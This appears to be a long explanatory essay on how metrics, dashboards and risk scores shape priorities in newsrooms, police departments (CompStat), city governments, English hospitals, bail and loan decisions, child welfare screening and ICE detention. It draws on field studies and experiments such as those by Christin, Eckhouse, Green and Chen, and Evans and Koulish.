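But the writers' feelings were a poor guide to what the site published. According to a review of Christin's book in the Sydney Review of Books, French editors watched the traffic figures but, unlike the Americans, did not treat them as a clear criterion for decisions. They felt responsible for covering important subjects whatever the traffic. Someone comparing the editors' decisions would have concluded that the dashboard had more power in New York, even though writers in Paris thought about clicks more often.

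The contrast may have more to do with who was in charge than with nationality. According to another review of the book, from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2021), the New York site had clear roles and centralized authority. At the Paris site, responsibility was diffuse, and journalists largely had to work out for themselves what counted as doing well. For a writer who hasn't been told what good work is, a number that updates every few seconds is an attractive substitute. A comparison of two websites can't separate this explanation from all the other differences between them, but a manager in either country could act on it.

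### Different stories, or the same ones in a different order?

Christin found that editors used live traffic data to rearrange stories on the homepage and to make headlines more appealing. These changes affect which events readers notice, but not which ones the newsroom reports. For example, an editor who moves a budget story below a celebrity story makes the budget story less prominent but keeps it on the site.

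Using traffic to decide where to place stories is hard to do well, because placement itself affects traffic. Suppose 100,000 people see the top story and 2% click on it, while 20,000 see a story further down and 3% click. The top story gets 2,000 clicks and the lower one 600. An editor who compares those totals will leave the stories where they are, although the lower one appealed more to the people who saw it. Researchers face the same problem. If popular stories are at the top of a homepage, editors may have promoted them for their traffic, or they may be popular because they are at the top. Knowing whether changes in a story's traffic tend to come before changes in its position would help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

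Traffic figures sometimes change which stories get written, as Gawker's follow-ups and the interactive projects at the *Times* show, but interviews can't establish how much coverage shifts overall. When Petre finished her fieldwork, many people speculated that metrics pushed out serious stories, but few had systematically analyzed what newsrooms published, so she called for more of that analysis. The most useful study would resemble Berman and Israeli's, comparing the mix of subjects in newsrooms before and after they got a dashboard with the mix in newsrooms that didn't have one yet. Newsrooms without dashboards are now hard to find because so many large publishers already use them.

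### Can traffic figures help journalism?

Some journalists think they can use analytics to improve their stories without using them to decide which stories are worth writing. A reporter at the *Times* told Petre she would love to know at which paragraph readers gave up, since she wrote as though they would finish. In 2014, a team of *Times* staff recommended that editors use analytics more, partly because reporters were finding figures on their own and might misread them.

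*Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) combines the two researchers' fieldwork, including 177 interviews, to study how journalists came to accept traffic data. Many journalists divided metrics into good and bad, often preferring time spent reading to clicks. Some pointed to serious stories that had also been popular, or had their newsroom design its own metric. Others argued that the figures gave readers a democratic say in the news, or that popular stories paid for important ones.

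Christin and Petre try to explain how journalists reconcile metrics with their values, but they leave open whether the journalists are right. The argument that popular stories subsidize investigative reporting is the easiest to check, because a publisher could see whether the money reaches its investigative reporters. The democratic argument has some force, because earlier journalists paid little attention to their readers. But a click only records what someone opened, and a reader may open a story about a celebrity and still want the paper to investigate the mayor.

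Journalists objected to metrics less as the 2010s went on. They may have learned to use them sensibly, or the metrics may have improved. Years of looking at the figures may also have changed what journalists thought good journalism was. The interviews alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Gawker's founder, Nick Denton, became less satisfied. At the end of 2014 he wrote that the company's journalists had become "slaves to the Facebook algorithm" and that the quality of their work had suffered. Just over a month later, he announced that the office wall screen would stop showing the traffic chart and instead show the best stories, chosen by a small group of senior editors who would also decide the bonuses. Petre advised skepticism, because Denton had talked before about caring less about traffic but had not much changed how he paid people.

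## What did police and city dashboards do to public priorities?

A number can affect people's work because they keep seeing it, or because they worry about what will happen to them if it is bad. Gawker could separate the two, since Nick Denton could take the traffic chart off the wall without changing how he paid his writers. Police departments, city governments and hospitals have usually combined them. They also keep records of arrests, crimes and waiting times, so researchers can check whether the numbers changed what these services did.

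### CompStat and CitiStat

In 1994 William Bratton, New York City's police commissioner, introduced CompStat, a system for mapping recent crimes and questioning precinct commanders about them. Twice a week, commanders explained to the department's leaders the crime in their areas and what they were doing about it. Those who answered poorly could face stern criticism or lose their commands. Bratton said that he ran the department like a business, with crime reduction as its profit. He announced that he aimed to cut crime by 10% in his first year and 15% in the next.

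Many reformers at the time favored community policing, which gave the police several goals, including good relations with residents, but CompStat put one goal above the others. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) quotes a 2013 internal New York police document by Ronald Wilhelmy, an assistant commissioner. He wrote that CompStat had ignored other core functions, chiefly public satisfaction, which he thought might be the department's highest priority.

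The number of reported crimes can mislead even as a measure of crime. Sparrow notes that the true number of victims is generally two or three times higher than reports suggest. A campaign against hidden crimes, such as bribery or violence within families, often has to start by getting more people to report them. A commander who has to show fewer reported crimes therefore has a reason not to start such a campaign.

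Other police departments copied CompStat, and then city governments did. Baltimore began its version, CitiStat, in 1999. According to Kitchin, Lauriault and McArdle's *Knowing and governing cities through urban indicators, city benchmarking and real-time dashboards*, the city's managers meet every week in a specially designed room and use dashboards to review each department, set new targets and discipline underachievement. Dozens of US cities have adopted similar systems. Holding staff to account through regular review of their numbers is known as metrics management.

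### An officer's choice

The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse built a simple model of how metrics management affects a police officer. In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020), a supervisor first decides how likely she is to check the officer's work. The officer then chooses between three ways of spending his time:

- Shirking, such as sleeping in the patrol car, is worth yₛ to him.
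- Guaranteed work, such as arresting people for minor drug offenses, is worth y_g and always produces something to show.
- Long-term work, such as cultivating informants or investigating a complex case, is worth y_l on average. It succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves him with nothing to show.

If the supervisor checks and the officer has nothing to show, the officer receives a penalty, z. The probability of a check is m, so his expected payoffs are yₛ − mz for shirking, y_g for guaranteed work and y_l − (1 − p)mz for long-term work. Long-term work carries a risk of punishment because the supervisor can't tell a stalled investigation from shirking.

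Suppose yₛ is 12, y_g is 6, y_l is 10, p is 0.4 and z is 10.

| Chance of a check (m) | Shirking | Guaranteed work | Long-term work | Officer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 10 | Shirking |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 | Long-term work |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | Guaranteed work |

Some monitoring helps here. When the level of monitoring, m, is between one half and two thirds, the officer does the long-term work his supervisor values most. Above two thirds, he switches to minor arrests, even though they both prefer long-term work.

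That useful range would disappear if p fell to 0.2 but larger rewards from the rarer successes kept y_l at 10. The officer would shirk until m reached 0.6 and then switch to minor arrests, so no amount of monitoring would get him to do long-term work. Monitoring is therefore least effective at encouraging the most uncertain kinds of work, unless the supervisor can distinguish a stalled project from an idle officer.

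Eckhouse also assumes that falsifying records always works. Recording a robbery as a lesser offense is easier than preventing one, and anyone who finds out will probably do so much later. The officer in the model never comes to believe that arrests are the point of policing, so he isn't surrogating. He responds only to the penalty, z, and monitoring would have no effect on him if z were zero.

### Arrests and records in 47 departments

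Eckhouse used newspapers, police websites and other public sources to find out when large US cities adopted CompStat or something similar. Her analysis covers 47 departments between 1990 and 2013. Like the study of online stores, it compares how each department changed after adoption with how the others changed over the same period.

After adopting CompStat, departments made at least 3,500 more arrests a year for minor offenses, about 12% of the median. Including New York raises the estimate to about 20,000, mostly because its police force is so large, so the lower figure is a better guide to other cities. "Minor" is used loosely here, since the category includes simple assault, fraud and weapons charges as well as drug charges, vandalism and disorderly conduct.

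These arrests are good evidence that officers did more guaranteed work, but weaker evidence that they did less long-term work, because nobody counts the disputes they mediated or the informants they got to know. Some of the extra arrests may have replaced idle time. Minor offenses rose as a share of all arrests, but only by 1.3 percentage points.

Eckhouse measured manipulation by tracking how often police declared rape reports "unfounded", meaning they had concluded that the crime didn't happen. After departments adopted CompStat, the unfounded share rose by 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.8%. If better record-keeping were the cause, the figures for car theft and murder should have changed too, but those changes were smaller and not statistically significant. The method assumes that the true share of false reports didn't happen to rise when a department adopted CompStat,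 which seems reasonable. It doesn't detect any other way of hiding a crime.

When police misclassify crimes, a serious problem can stay off their agenda. In 2002, New York police under pressure to report fewer crimes recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighborhood as trespassing or other misdemeanors. CompStat's maps were supposed to reveal such patterns, but nobody saw this one until the attacker confessed and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints.

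Eckhouse found no fall in serious crime. Her estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 6,000 reported crimes a year for each department, so a modest fall remains possible. But if police were also hiding crimes, the official figures should have fallen even without a real improvement, so the fact that they didn't is stronger evidence that crime did not fall.

New York's police still credit data with their successes. Police1's *NYPD data shows record-low numbers of shooting victims in first 9 months* (2026) quotes the commissioner, Jessica Tisch, attributing the record to sending officers where the data show they are needed. She may be right, but one city's record can't show what would have happened under another strategy.

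Pasha, Kroll and Ash found a more favorable result on crime. In small and medium-sized US cities over 14 years, crime fell somewhat after police departments adopted CompStat, though the reduction varied by type of crime. They also found that Black people, especially juveniles, became more likely to be arrested. The departments that adopted CompStat already had different trends from the others, so CompStat may not have caused all of the changes in crime and arrests.

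The two studies cover cities of different sizes and don't necessarily conflict. Both found drawbacks that would not come up in a weekly meeting about serious crime. If CompStat does reduce crime somewhat, a city has to decide whether the reduction justifies the extra arrests, which a map of robberies and burglaries doesn't show.

Arguments about the records themselves continue. An investigation of the Washington, DC, police by the city's inspector general, covering 2015 to 2025, found a prolonged breakdown in the department's controls on crime data but did not indicate fraud or intent (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The inspector general linked classification errors to the closing of an independent review unit in 2013.

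Congress had already divided along party lines over whether police misclassified crimes deliberately. FOX 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee accuses DC police chief of manipulating crime data* describes a report by the committee's Republican majority. The report alleged that police had reclassified burglaries as unlawful entries, which the department's daily crime report leaves out, and that superiors humiliated commanders who reported rising crime. The committee's Democrats replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* that testimony from eight current and former commanders extensively rebutted the charge of deliberate manipulation. A commander using the data to decide where to send officers won't see a misclassified burglary on the map, whether or not the change was deliberate.

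### What happened at the meetings

The increase in arrests suggests that CompStat changed police work a great deal, but Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd (2007), in *Making Sense of COMPSTAT*, found less change in the departments they visited in Lowell, Massachusetts; Minneapolis; and Newark, New Jersey, in 2000 and 2001. They attended 44 meetings, conducted 70 interviews and surveyed 450 patrol officers. They had chosen departments that were far along with CompStat, so half-hearted adoption can't easily explain why they found less change.

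Commanders paid more attention to crime in their districts. The departments, which had previously reviewed their main crime statistics once a year, now usually had new figures by the next day. Commanders spent hours studying reports before a meeting. One in Lowell said he could not claim to have missed crimes that were shown on a map.

But the data had little effect on where the departments put their officers. Lowell and Newark divided resources among districts roughly by population or area. When a Lowell commander suggested using CompStat more scientifically to allocate officers, he got little response. Business owners and the editor of the local newspaper wanted police to be visible downtown, and a city councilor wanted more officers on foot in one neighborhood. These people kept the influence over the agenda that they had before CompStat.

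Police tactics changed little too. At one meeting in Lowell, the map showed that somebody had been smashing car windows. The chief asked how the department had handled this before, and his deputy recalled clamping down on traffic violations in the hope of catching a kid who would talk. Willis and colleagues compare this style of policing to whack-a-mole. Commanders rushed to respond wherever crime rose and considered the problem solved once the cluster disappeared from the map. CompStat's designers had wanted them to ask what was causing a problem and whether their response had worked, but the pressure for quick answers left little time for either question.

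Willis and colleagues conclude that the departments adopted CompStat largely to look modern and effective. Before then, crime was stable or falling in all three cities, although murders had risen in Minneapolis. None of the people they interviewed doubted that CompStat reduced crime, even though nobody had rigorously tested whether it did. The departments copied the parts outsiders could see, such as the maps and meetings, and mostly kept their existing routines.

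Minneapolis went further and told patrol officers to spend their free time in problem areas and enforce the law strictly against minor offenses. Some complained that answering 911 calls was no longer a priority. This fits Eckhouse's finding of more minor arrests but suggests another reason for them, which is that leaders asked for strict enforcement. Eckhouse replies that departments mostly adopted CompStat to reduce serious crime and control their operations better, and that the strict approach to minor offenses spread separately. Her national figures can't show how many departments did what Minneapolis did.

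### Data in Los Angeles

By the 2010s, police had tools much more advanced than a weekly map. For *Big Data Surveillance*, Brayne (2017) spent two and a half years doing fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department, observing and interviewing 75 people. She found that some of the most talked-about tools changed the least.

One tool predicted where crime would happen. Officers began their shifts with maps of 500-foot-square boxes where they were supposed to spend their spare time. Many told Brayne that they already knew where the crime was. A captain liked to ask them why, if they knew so much after ten years, there was still crime there. A supervisor found the forecasts useful because crime had become so low that people saw a pattern in three or four incidents and overreacted. In his case, the tool could keep police from prioritizing a problem that didn't exist.

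One division also gave people points for things such as a violent record or gang membership, plus one point for every contact with the police. Officers used the scores to choose whom to watch, and each stop raised the person's score. Five stops for things like jaywalking added as many points as an earlier handgun arrest. Even so, Brayne considers the system mostly a numerical version of what officers had done before.

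She saw a more fundamental change when the department combined separate databases. Cameras recorded the license plate of every passing car, not only suspects' cars. A Palantir platform could link a person of interest to addresses, phone numbers, relatives and coworkers, including people who had never had contact with the police. After three thefts of copper wire, investigators searched for cars recorded near all three sites around the times of the thefts, and found the one involved. Asking which cars had been near all three sites would have been pointless without the combined data.

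The same data made it easy to ask about people nobody suspected of a crime. One detective could see how many times other officers had searched for a name. He treated those searches as a kind of evidence, telling Brayne that someone who had done nothing wrong would not come up very often.

At industry conferences, Brayne often saw vendors demonstrate a use from another field, usually the military, and ask whether the police would like something similar. This was more common than police describing their needs and vendors offering solutions, which she had expected and which the usual view of analytics tools would predict. She writes that the vendors "helped create new kinds of institutional demand." A civilian employee of the department complained that it kept collecting data without thinking "to what end."

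Police officers in Los Angeles kept their own locations off the dashboard. Every patrol car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the devices stayed off because the officers' union objected. As a result, the department could track other people's cars more easily than its own. This shows that people with enough power can still decide what a tool measures. Los Angeles was unusually advanced, so other departments may have changed less.

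### Knowing a city by its numbers

City dashboards track unemployment, air quality and late trains as well as crime. Kitchin and colleagues, who helped to build one for Dublin, argue that such indicators have become a "de facto civic epistemology", an accepted way of knowing how a city is doing. They accept that numbers are useful and can replace anecdotes and favoritism, but object that a dashboard seems to show the city as it is, even though somebody chose what to include, often because the data already existed. The number of patent applications may stand for innovation, for instance. Once officials use these indicators to set budgets and judge staff, the indicators also begin to shape the city.

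City rankings can shape policy through weights that nobody voted on. In 2012, the Global Cities Index from the consulting firm A.T. Kearney gave business activity and human capital 30% each, information exchange and cultural experience 15% each, and political engagement 10%. If every part uses the same scale, a ten-point gain in business activity adds 3 points to a city's total, while the same gain in political engagement adds 1. A mayor who tries to climb the ranking accepts, perhaps without realizing it, that business activity counts three times as much as political engagement.

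In their reply, *The minority report*, Holden and Moreno Pires (2015) point out that officials also do harm when they act on too little data, and that many people still can't get their governments to release any. They think CitiStat made officials more accountable because staff regularly had to present their results to politicians. They also object to treating all indicators as something managers impose on residents. In Seattle, local people helped choose a set of indicators for the city and picked the number of salmon returning to nearby streams to spawn. To residents, the salmon represented the state of the environment, the economy and their cultural heritage.

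A salmon count is as narrow as any crime statistic. It differs from a vendor's standard dashboard because residents chose it openly and could explain what it represented, so they were well placed to notice if it stopped representing that. The example doesn't show that Seattle's government acted differently as a result. Similarly, Kitchin and colleagues show that cities use indicators for budgets and discipline, but not which decisions would have been different without them.

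### Hospital waiting times

British hospitals offer better comparisons because England, Scotland and Wales shared a health policy until 1999, after which each ran its own part of the National Health Service. In 2000 the English government announced that the longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment would fall from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. It also gave each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, a public rating of zero to three stars, based mostly on nine key targets, six of them about waiting. Under this regime, which became known as "targets and terror", twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

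*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares English trusts with Welsh ones, whose funding grew at a similar rate. It estimates that in a typical English trust, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits longer than those limits. The 9-month target reduced the number of people waiting 9 to 12 months by 67%.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland and found that the average wait fell by 13 days, with much larger falls among the longest waits. The paper also looked for harm elsewhere, but hospitals treated more planned patients, emergency care did not appear to shrink, and quality of care did not fall on the measures used.

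Managers manipulated some waiting lists. Hospitals could suspend patients who were not medically ready or could not attend, and suspended time did not count toward their wait. Propper and colleagues found signs that hospitals used suspensions and removals to help meet the targets, though apparently without harming patients' health. Besley and colleagues found that some early reordering of patients raised the average wait even as hospitals met specific targets.

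England also had more room to improve than Scotland, where the limit on waits was already 12 months. In a separate paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues report that the comparison depends on whether the data are published or unpublished, but that England's long waits fell relative to Scotland's in both datasets.

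From 2004, a government target required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours, later lowered to 95%. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* notes that managers could lose their jobs for missing it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14%. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to give more treatment and admit more patients. In an earlier draft (2019), Gruber and colleagues compared patients by severity and hospitals by crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, not the extra admissions, had saved the lives.

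Eckhouse's model helps explain why these targets did more good than CompStat. Both pushed people towards work with visible results, but a patient benefits directly from a shorter wait, and hospitals have considerable control over waiting times. An extra arrest for vandalism may do nothing about serious crime, which depends on much besides the police. The change in priorities was also deliberate. Reducing waiting lists had been one of the governing party's election pledges, so voters could accept or reject it.

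### Display and punishment

Wales also had targets, and a public website showed likely waiting times. But Welsh hospitals faced no equivalent sanctions for missing targets, and people in the health service thought failure would bring extra money. England's better results therefore suggest that the consequences of missing a target matter more than having one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal, because the English system was also simpler and more public. Welsh trusts had 104 targets in 2003–04 and no star ratings. English managers had nine key targets, so they would know what to work on first even without the threat of being fired.

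Besley and colleagues cite reviews finding that publishing performance data often had little effect by itself, in settings from American health care to Norwegian primary schools. An exception was a US register of the toxic chemicals that companies released. The register imposed no penalties, but releases fell by 45% in its first eight years. The researchers who reported this drop credited public pressure on the worst polluters.

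In the laboratory, by contrast, Chang and colleagues changed people's choices just by showing one attribute as a number. Their participants had to choose between two options, while a hospital manager who reads a table of waiting times may have no decision to make that day. The change in how people weigh attributes may also be too small to detect in a hospital's results.

People may also feel punished when nobody means to punish them. Nobody Willis and colleagues interviewed could remember a commander losing a post over poor results, and the meetings were rarely confrontational. People of all ranks still saw the meetings as punitive, partly because of New York's reputation. The officer in Eckhouse's model responds to the penalty he expects, so a chief who wants to use a map only for information may have to convince commanders that they won't be punished for reporting bad news.

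Some governments try to use indicators only as background. Cities in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, share a monitor with nearly 200 indicators. Kitchin and colleagues contrast this with Baltimore's use of targets and discipline. Sparrow recommends a similar approach to the Flemish one for the police and compares it to flying. A Boeing 737 pilot has at least 50 kinds of information available and needs at least seven to tell whether the plane is about to stall, but nobody judges the pilot by a single dial.

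He also asks police chiefs to consider a case in which calls about domestic violence have risen sharply in six months, while killings linked to it have fallen by a third. The calls may have risen because more victims trust the police enough to ask for help, and earlier help may have saved some of their lives. A chief who treats the calls as information can try to find out whether this is what happened, but one who has promised fewer calls has to report the rise as a failure.

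## Do risk scores change what officials are trying to achieve?

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial has to balance several aims, unlike a police chief who has promised fewer calls about domestic violence and has one number to improve. The judge wants the defendant to return to court and commit no crimes in the meantime, but she also has to protect his liberty, because no court has convicted him and he may lose his job if he is jailed. A risk score estimates only the danger of releasing him. It may improve her own estimate of that danger without changing how she weighs it against his liberty, as the usual view of such tools assumes, or it may lead her to give the danger more weight.

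### Separating estimates from weights

If judges jail more defendants after seeing risk scores, researchers can't tell from the decisions alone whether the judges' estimates of risk or their priorities have changed. To find out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the score for defendants whom the judges considered equally risky.

Green and Chen therefore divide a decision into two stages, in which a person first estimates the risk and then weighs it against other aims. If a score affects only the estimate, people who think a defendant has a 30% risk should detain him equally often whether or not they saw a score.

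Green and Chen asked some participants to estimate risks and others to make decisions. Asking each person to do both would have spoiled the experiment, because a question about risk makes people think about risk. The researchers recruited 2,140 members of the US public online in 2020. About a quarter estimated risks and the rest made decisions, and some people in each group saw a risk score while others didn't. For each case, about 18 people estimated the risk with the score and about 18 without it. The researchers used the average estimates to represent what the decision makers believed about the risk.

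Of the participants, 1,040 dealt with defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 with applications for government home improvement loans. These loans are meant to help people on low incomes who can't get affordable bank credit, so refusing every risky applicant would defeat their purpose. The scores were percentages, such as a 30% chance of default, and came without a recommendation.

### Decisions at the same estimated risk

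The table shows how often participants detained a defendant or refused a loan at the same estimated risk, according to Green and Chen's statistical model.

| Estimated risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
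| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the bail setting, participants who saw a score were more lenient towards low-risk defendants and harsher towards high-risk ones. In the loan setting, those who saw one were more likely to refuse loans at every level of risk.

Green and Chen then simulated decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and 4,000 loan applicants to see how much these shifts mattered. Without a score, participants would have refused 22.2% of loans. The score lowered most estimates of risk, so if it had changed nothing else, refusals would have fallen to 14.9%. When the simulation included the change in how participants treated risk, refusals were 23.2%. The paper's main figure, an 8.3% reduction in aid, is the difference in percentage points between 14.9% and 23.2%. Refusals were only one point higher than they would have been without the score.

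In the bail setting, the shift widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. In the court data behind the experiment, 33.1% of Black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants missed court or were arrested again after their release, a difference Green and Chen trace to past and present oppression. Giving risk more weight therefore counts against Black defendants more often.

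But the shift also reduced detention, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white ones. In the simulation, better estimates alone would not have reduced it. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail might welcome this result, but it would not please someone who mainly wants to narrow the racial gap. Green and Chen's strongest complaint is that nobody would have debated or voted on such a change.

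### Did the participants' priorities change?

The participants didn't report any change. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four aims according to how much each should matter. Those who had seen loan scores gave the applicant's likelihood of repaying an average of 39.3 points, and those who hadn't gave it 41.0, a difference that is not statistically significant. When asked directly, people who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Experiments on quantification fixation found a similar gap between what people chose and what they called important.

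Green and Chen conclude that participants didn't recognize the tool's influence. But participants would also have reported no change if their priorities had stayed the same, and both results can be explained without a change in priorities.

The bail result could come from people agreeing more about the risks. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they estimate at above 50%. Without a score, five people might estimate one defendant's risk at 30%, 45%, 65%, 75% and 85%. The average is 60%, and three of the five would detain him. If a score brought their estimates to 55%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 65%, the average would still be 60%, but all five would detain him. For a defendant with a low average estimate, closer agreement would mean fewer detentions. Closer agreement could therefore produce the pattern in the table without anyone changing the cutoff. Green and Chen present evidence against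 several other explanations, including greater confidence, but they don't test this one.

Closer agreement can't explain why loan refusals rose even at low levels of risk. Participants may instead have judged applicants against one another. Without a score, they estimated the average applicant's risk of default at 38.5%, although only about 15% of these borrowers had defaulted. With the score, their average estimate fell to 24.3%, but they still refused between a fifth and a quarter of applicants. If they were refusing whoever looked worst, lower estimates for everyone wouldn't change how many they refused, and refusals at low levels of risk could rise without participants becoming stricter.

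Green and Chen could check this by telling another group that about 15% of borrowers default, without scoring individual applicants. If that group made lower estimates but did not refuse fewer loans, the individual scores would not be needed to explain the result. Either way, policymakers who expected better estimates to produce more loans would have been disappointed.

### Lay participants and judges

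The participants were not judges or loan officers, and Green and Chen call this the study's main limitation. They defend the choice by noting that judges show many of the same biases as lay people, and that financial professionals can be even more susceptible to some of them. Their own earlier experiments with the public found racial biases like those other researchers had observed among judges using risk scores. A laboratory test can also reveal a problem before a government uses a tool on real defendants.

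Research on professionals gives this defense some support. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk score made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. But that experiment could not show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave it, either.

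Even with similar biases, judges may decide differently from Green and Chen's participants, who spent about 19 minutes on the whole experiment and whose choices sent nobody to jail. Judges have professional habits, hear from lawyers, and may have to defend their decisions in public. They may also resent the tool. Studies of real courts have found that judges often reject recommendations to release people, so detention remains higher than reformers expected.

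### Child welfare workers in Colorado

Researchers rarely get to hear officials discuss a score while making a decision. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers considered 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. For each report, the team decided whether to investigate or take no further action. The county chose at random which teams could see the score.

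The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. The model used 460 pieces of information about the family's past, but nothing from the new report.

Caseworkers found middling scores useless because they had to decide whether to investigate. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." They paid more attention to very high and very low scores. The screen also showed the predicted percentage of children at each score who would be removed from their homes, but the caseworkers discussed only the score itself. When a score agreed with their view, they accepted it and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question such a score.

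When a score disagreed with caseworkers' judgment, they looked for reasons it was wrong. They said it relied too much on history, gave too much weight to things like a parent's drinking, or missed the circumstances. One team took no action on a child who scored 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers sometimes guessed the score before looking, and they consistently expected a family with a long history to get a high one.

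Some of these objections were reasonable. The caseworkers wanted to know whether the new report described something that needed investigation, but the score used records from before the report to predict removal from home. A child with little in those records and a new injury could get a low score and still need a visit that day. If the team had relied on the score alone to decide whether to investigate, it would have made an error of the third kind, which means answering the wrong question.

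Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions. Teams changed their minds after seeing a score in only two cases, both times towards more investigation. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider cuts it had thought might be scratches, and a score of 20 led another to alert the colleagues already handling the child's case. Eiermann and colleagues also cite a related randomized trial, which found suggestive evidence that access to the score made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. So the tool may have made caseworkers slightly more cautious, as Green and Chen would predict.

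The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the caseworkers and the laboratory participants. Green and Chen's participants saw the score together with the description of the person. The caseworkers opened it only after they had discussed the family and reached a view, so it could not shape their first impression. They also had to convince one another, and could draw on their knowledge of local services and of how reliable different informants were.

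The study covered one county soon after the tool arrived, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them, so they may have been keener than usual to show independent judgment. Still, they showed no general hostility to the tool, and although the procedure required them to look at it, many did not find it informative.

### Using scores for existing aims

The caseworkers' behavior fits a rival account, in which officials already know what they want and use a tool when it helps them get it. If that account is right, buying a tool changes the reasons officials give for their decisions more than it changes their priorities.

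Martha Feldman and James March gave the classic version of this account in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), which tried to explain why organizations collect so much information that they don't use. People gather facts after they have made a decision, and ask for more reports while ignoring the ones they have. Asking for information can be useful even when it doesn't affect the decision, because it makes decision makers appear to reason carefully, and people respect that. A risk score can therefore be valuable to an official even if it never changes her mind.

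Judges describe using scores in a similar way. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes. One judge said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. Another, like the caseworkers, found scores helpful only when they were very high or very low.

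The judges also set scores aside. One rejected a high score for a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a defendant with a low score who had used a gun with a high-capacity magazine. In both cases, the judge relied on her own idea of what made someone dangerous.

Judges also had a political reason to mention scores. They feared releasing someone who then hurt a person and made the news, but faced no similar criticism for detaining someone harmless. A judge who followed the score could put some of the blame on the tool. One judge admitted that scores sometimes provided "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as setting bond for a defendant the victim wanted locked up.

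Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimate punitive decisions. The interviews are convincing evidence that judges were selective, but less convincing evidence that they were punitive. The judge with the reluctant victim used a score to be lenient, and the judge in the crack case ignored one to be lenient. Esthappan acknowledges that the study doesn't systematically measure outcomes. The judges may also have described themselves flatteringly, because a judge would probably rather say she uses a score than admit it influences her without her noticing, as may have happened to Green and Chen's participants.

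A risk score may change a judge's decisions even if her aims stay the same. Suppose she already wants to release a defendant but fears bad press. A low score makes release safer for her, while a high score makes it riskier because a reporter could later ask why she ignored it. The score therefore affects which of her aims she is willing to act on. In a table of court decisions, this would look the same as a change in her priorities.

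### Who changed the detention tool?

Officials can also change a tool to suit their aims. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that recommended whether Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) should detain or release an immigrant. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) explains that the department intended the tool to curb detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others. An ICE officer entered the details of each case, and a supervisor accepted or overrode the recommendation.

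*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) traces several rounds of changes to the tool's scoring rules, which Evans and Koulish obtained after years of requests and a federal lawsuit. In January 2014, ICE headquarters adjusted the scoring to match the agency's priorities and its staff's existing decisions more closely. ICE predicted in a memo to field offices that supervisors would need to override the tool less often. It raised the severity of drug possession from low to medium and lowered the cutoff for a moderate risk to public safety. Two recent traffic offenses other than drunk driving could now make someone a moderate risk.

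Some of ICE's changes were more lenient, such as reducing the severity of petty theft and illegal re-entry. But the documents don't show that people the tool had rated as low risk were committing crimes after their release. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the changes and received none. Supervisors had been detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing, and ICE resolved the disagreement by changing the tool.

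In February 2015, ICE tied the scoring more closely to the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Entering the country after January 1, 2014 now counted heavily toward a person's flight risk, while ties to home and community became largely irrelevant. The tool also stopped recommending release on bond for anyone.

The most drastic change came on June 5, 2017, under President Trump, when ICE removed the recommendation to release. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), the department said it had done so to align the process with the president's executive order on immigration enforcement. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also cut the referral rate by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

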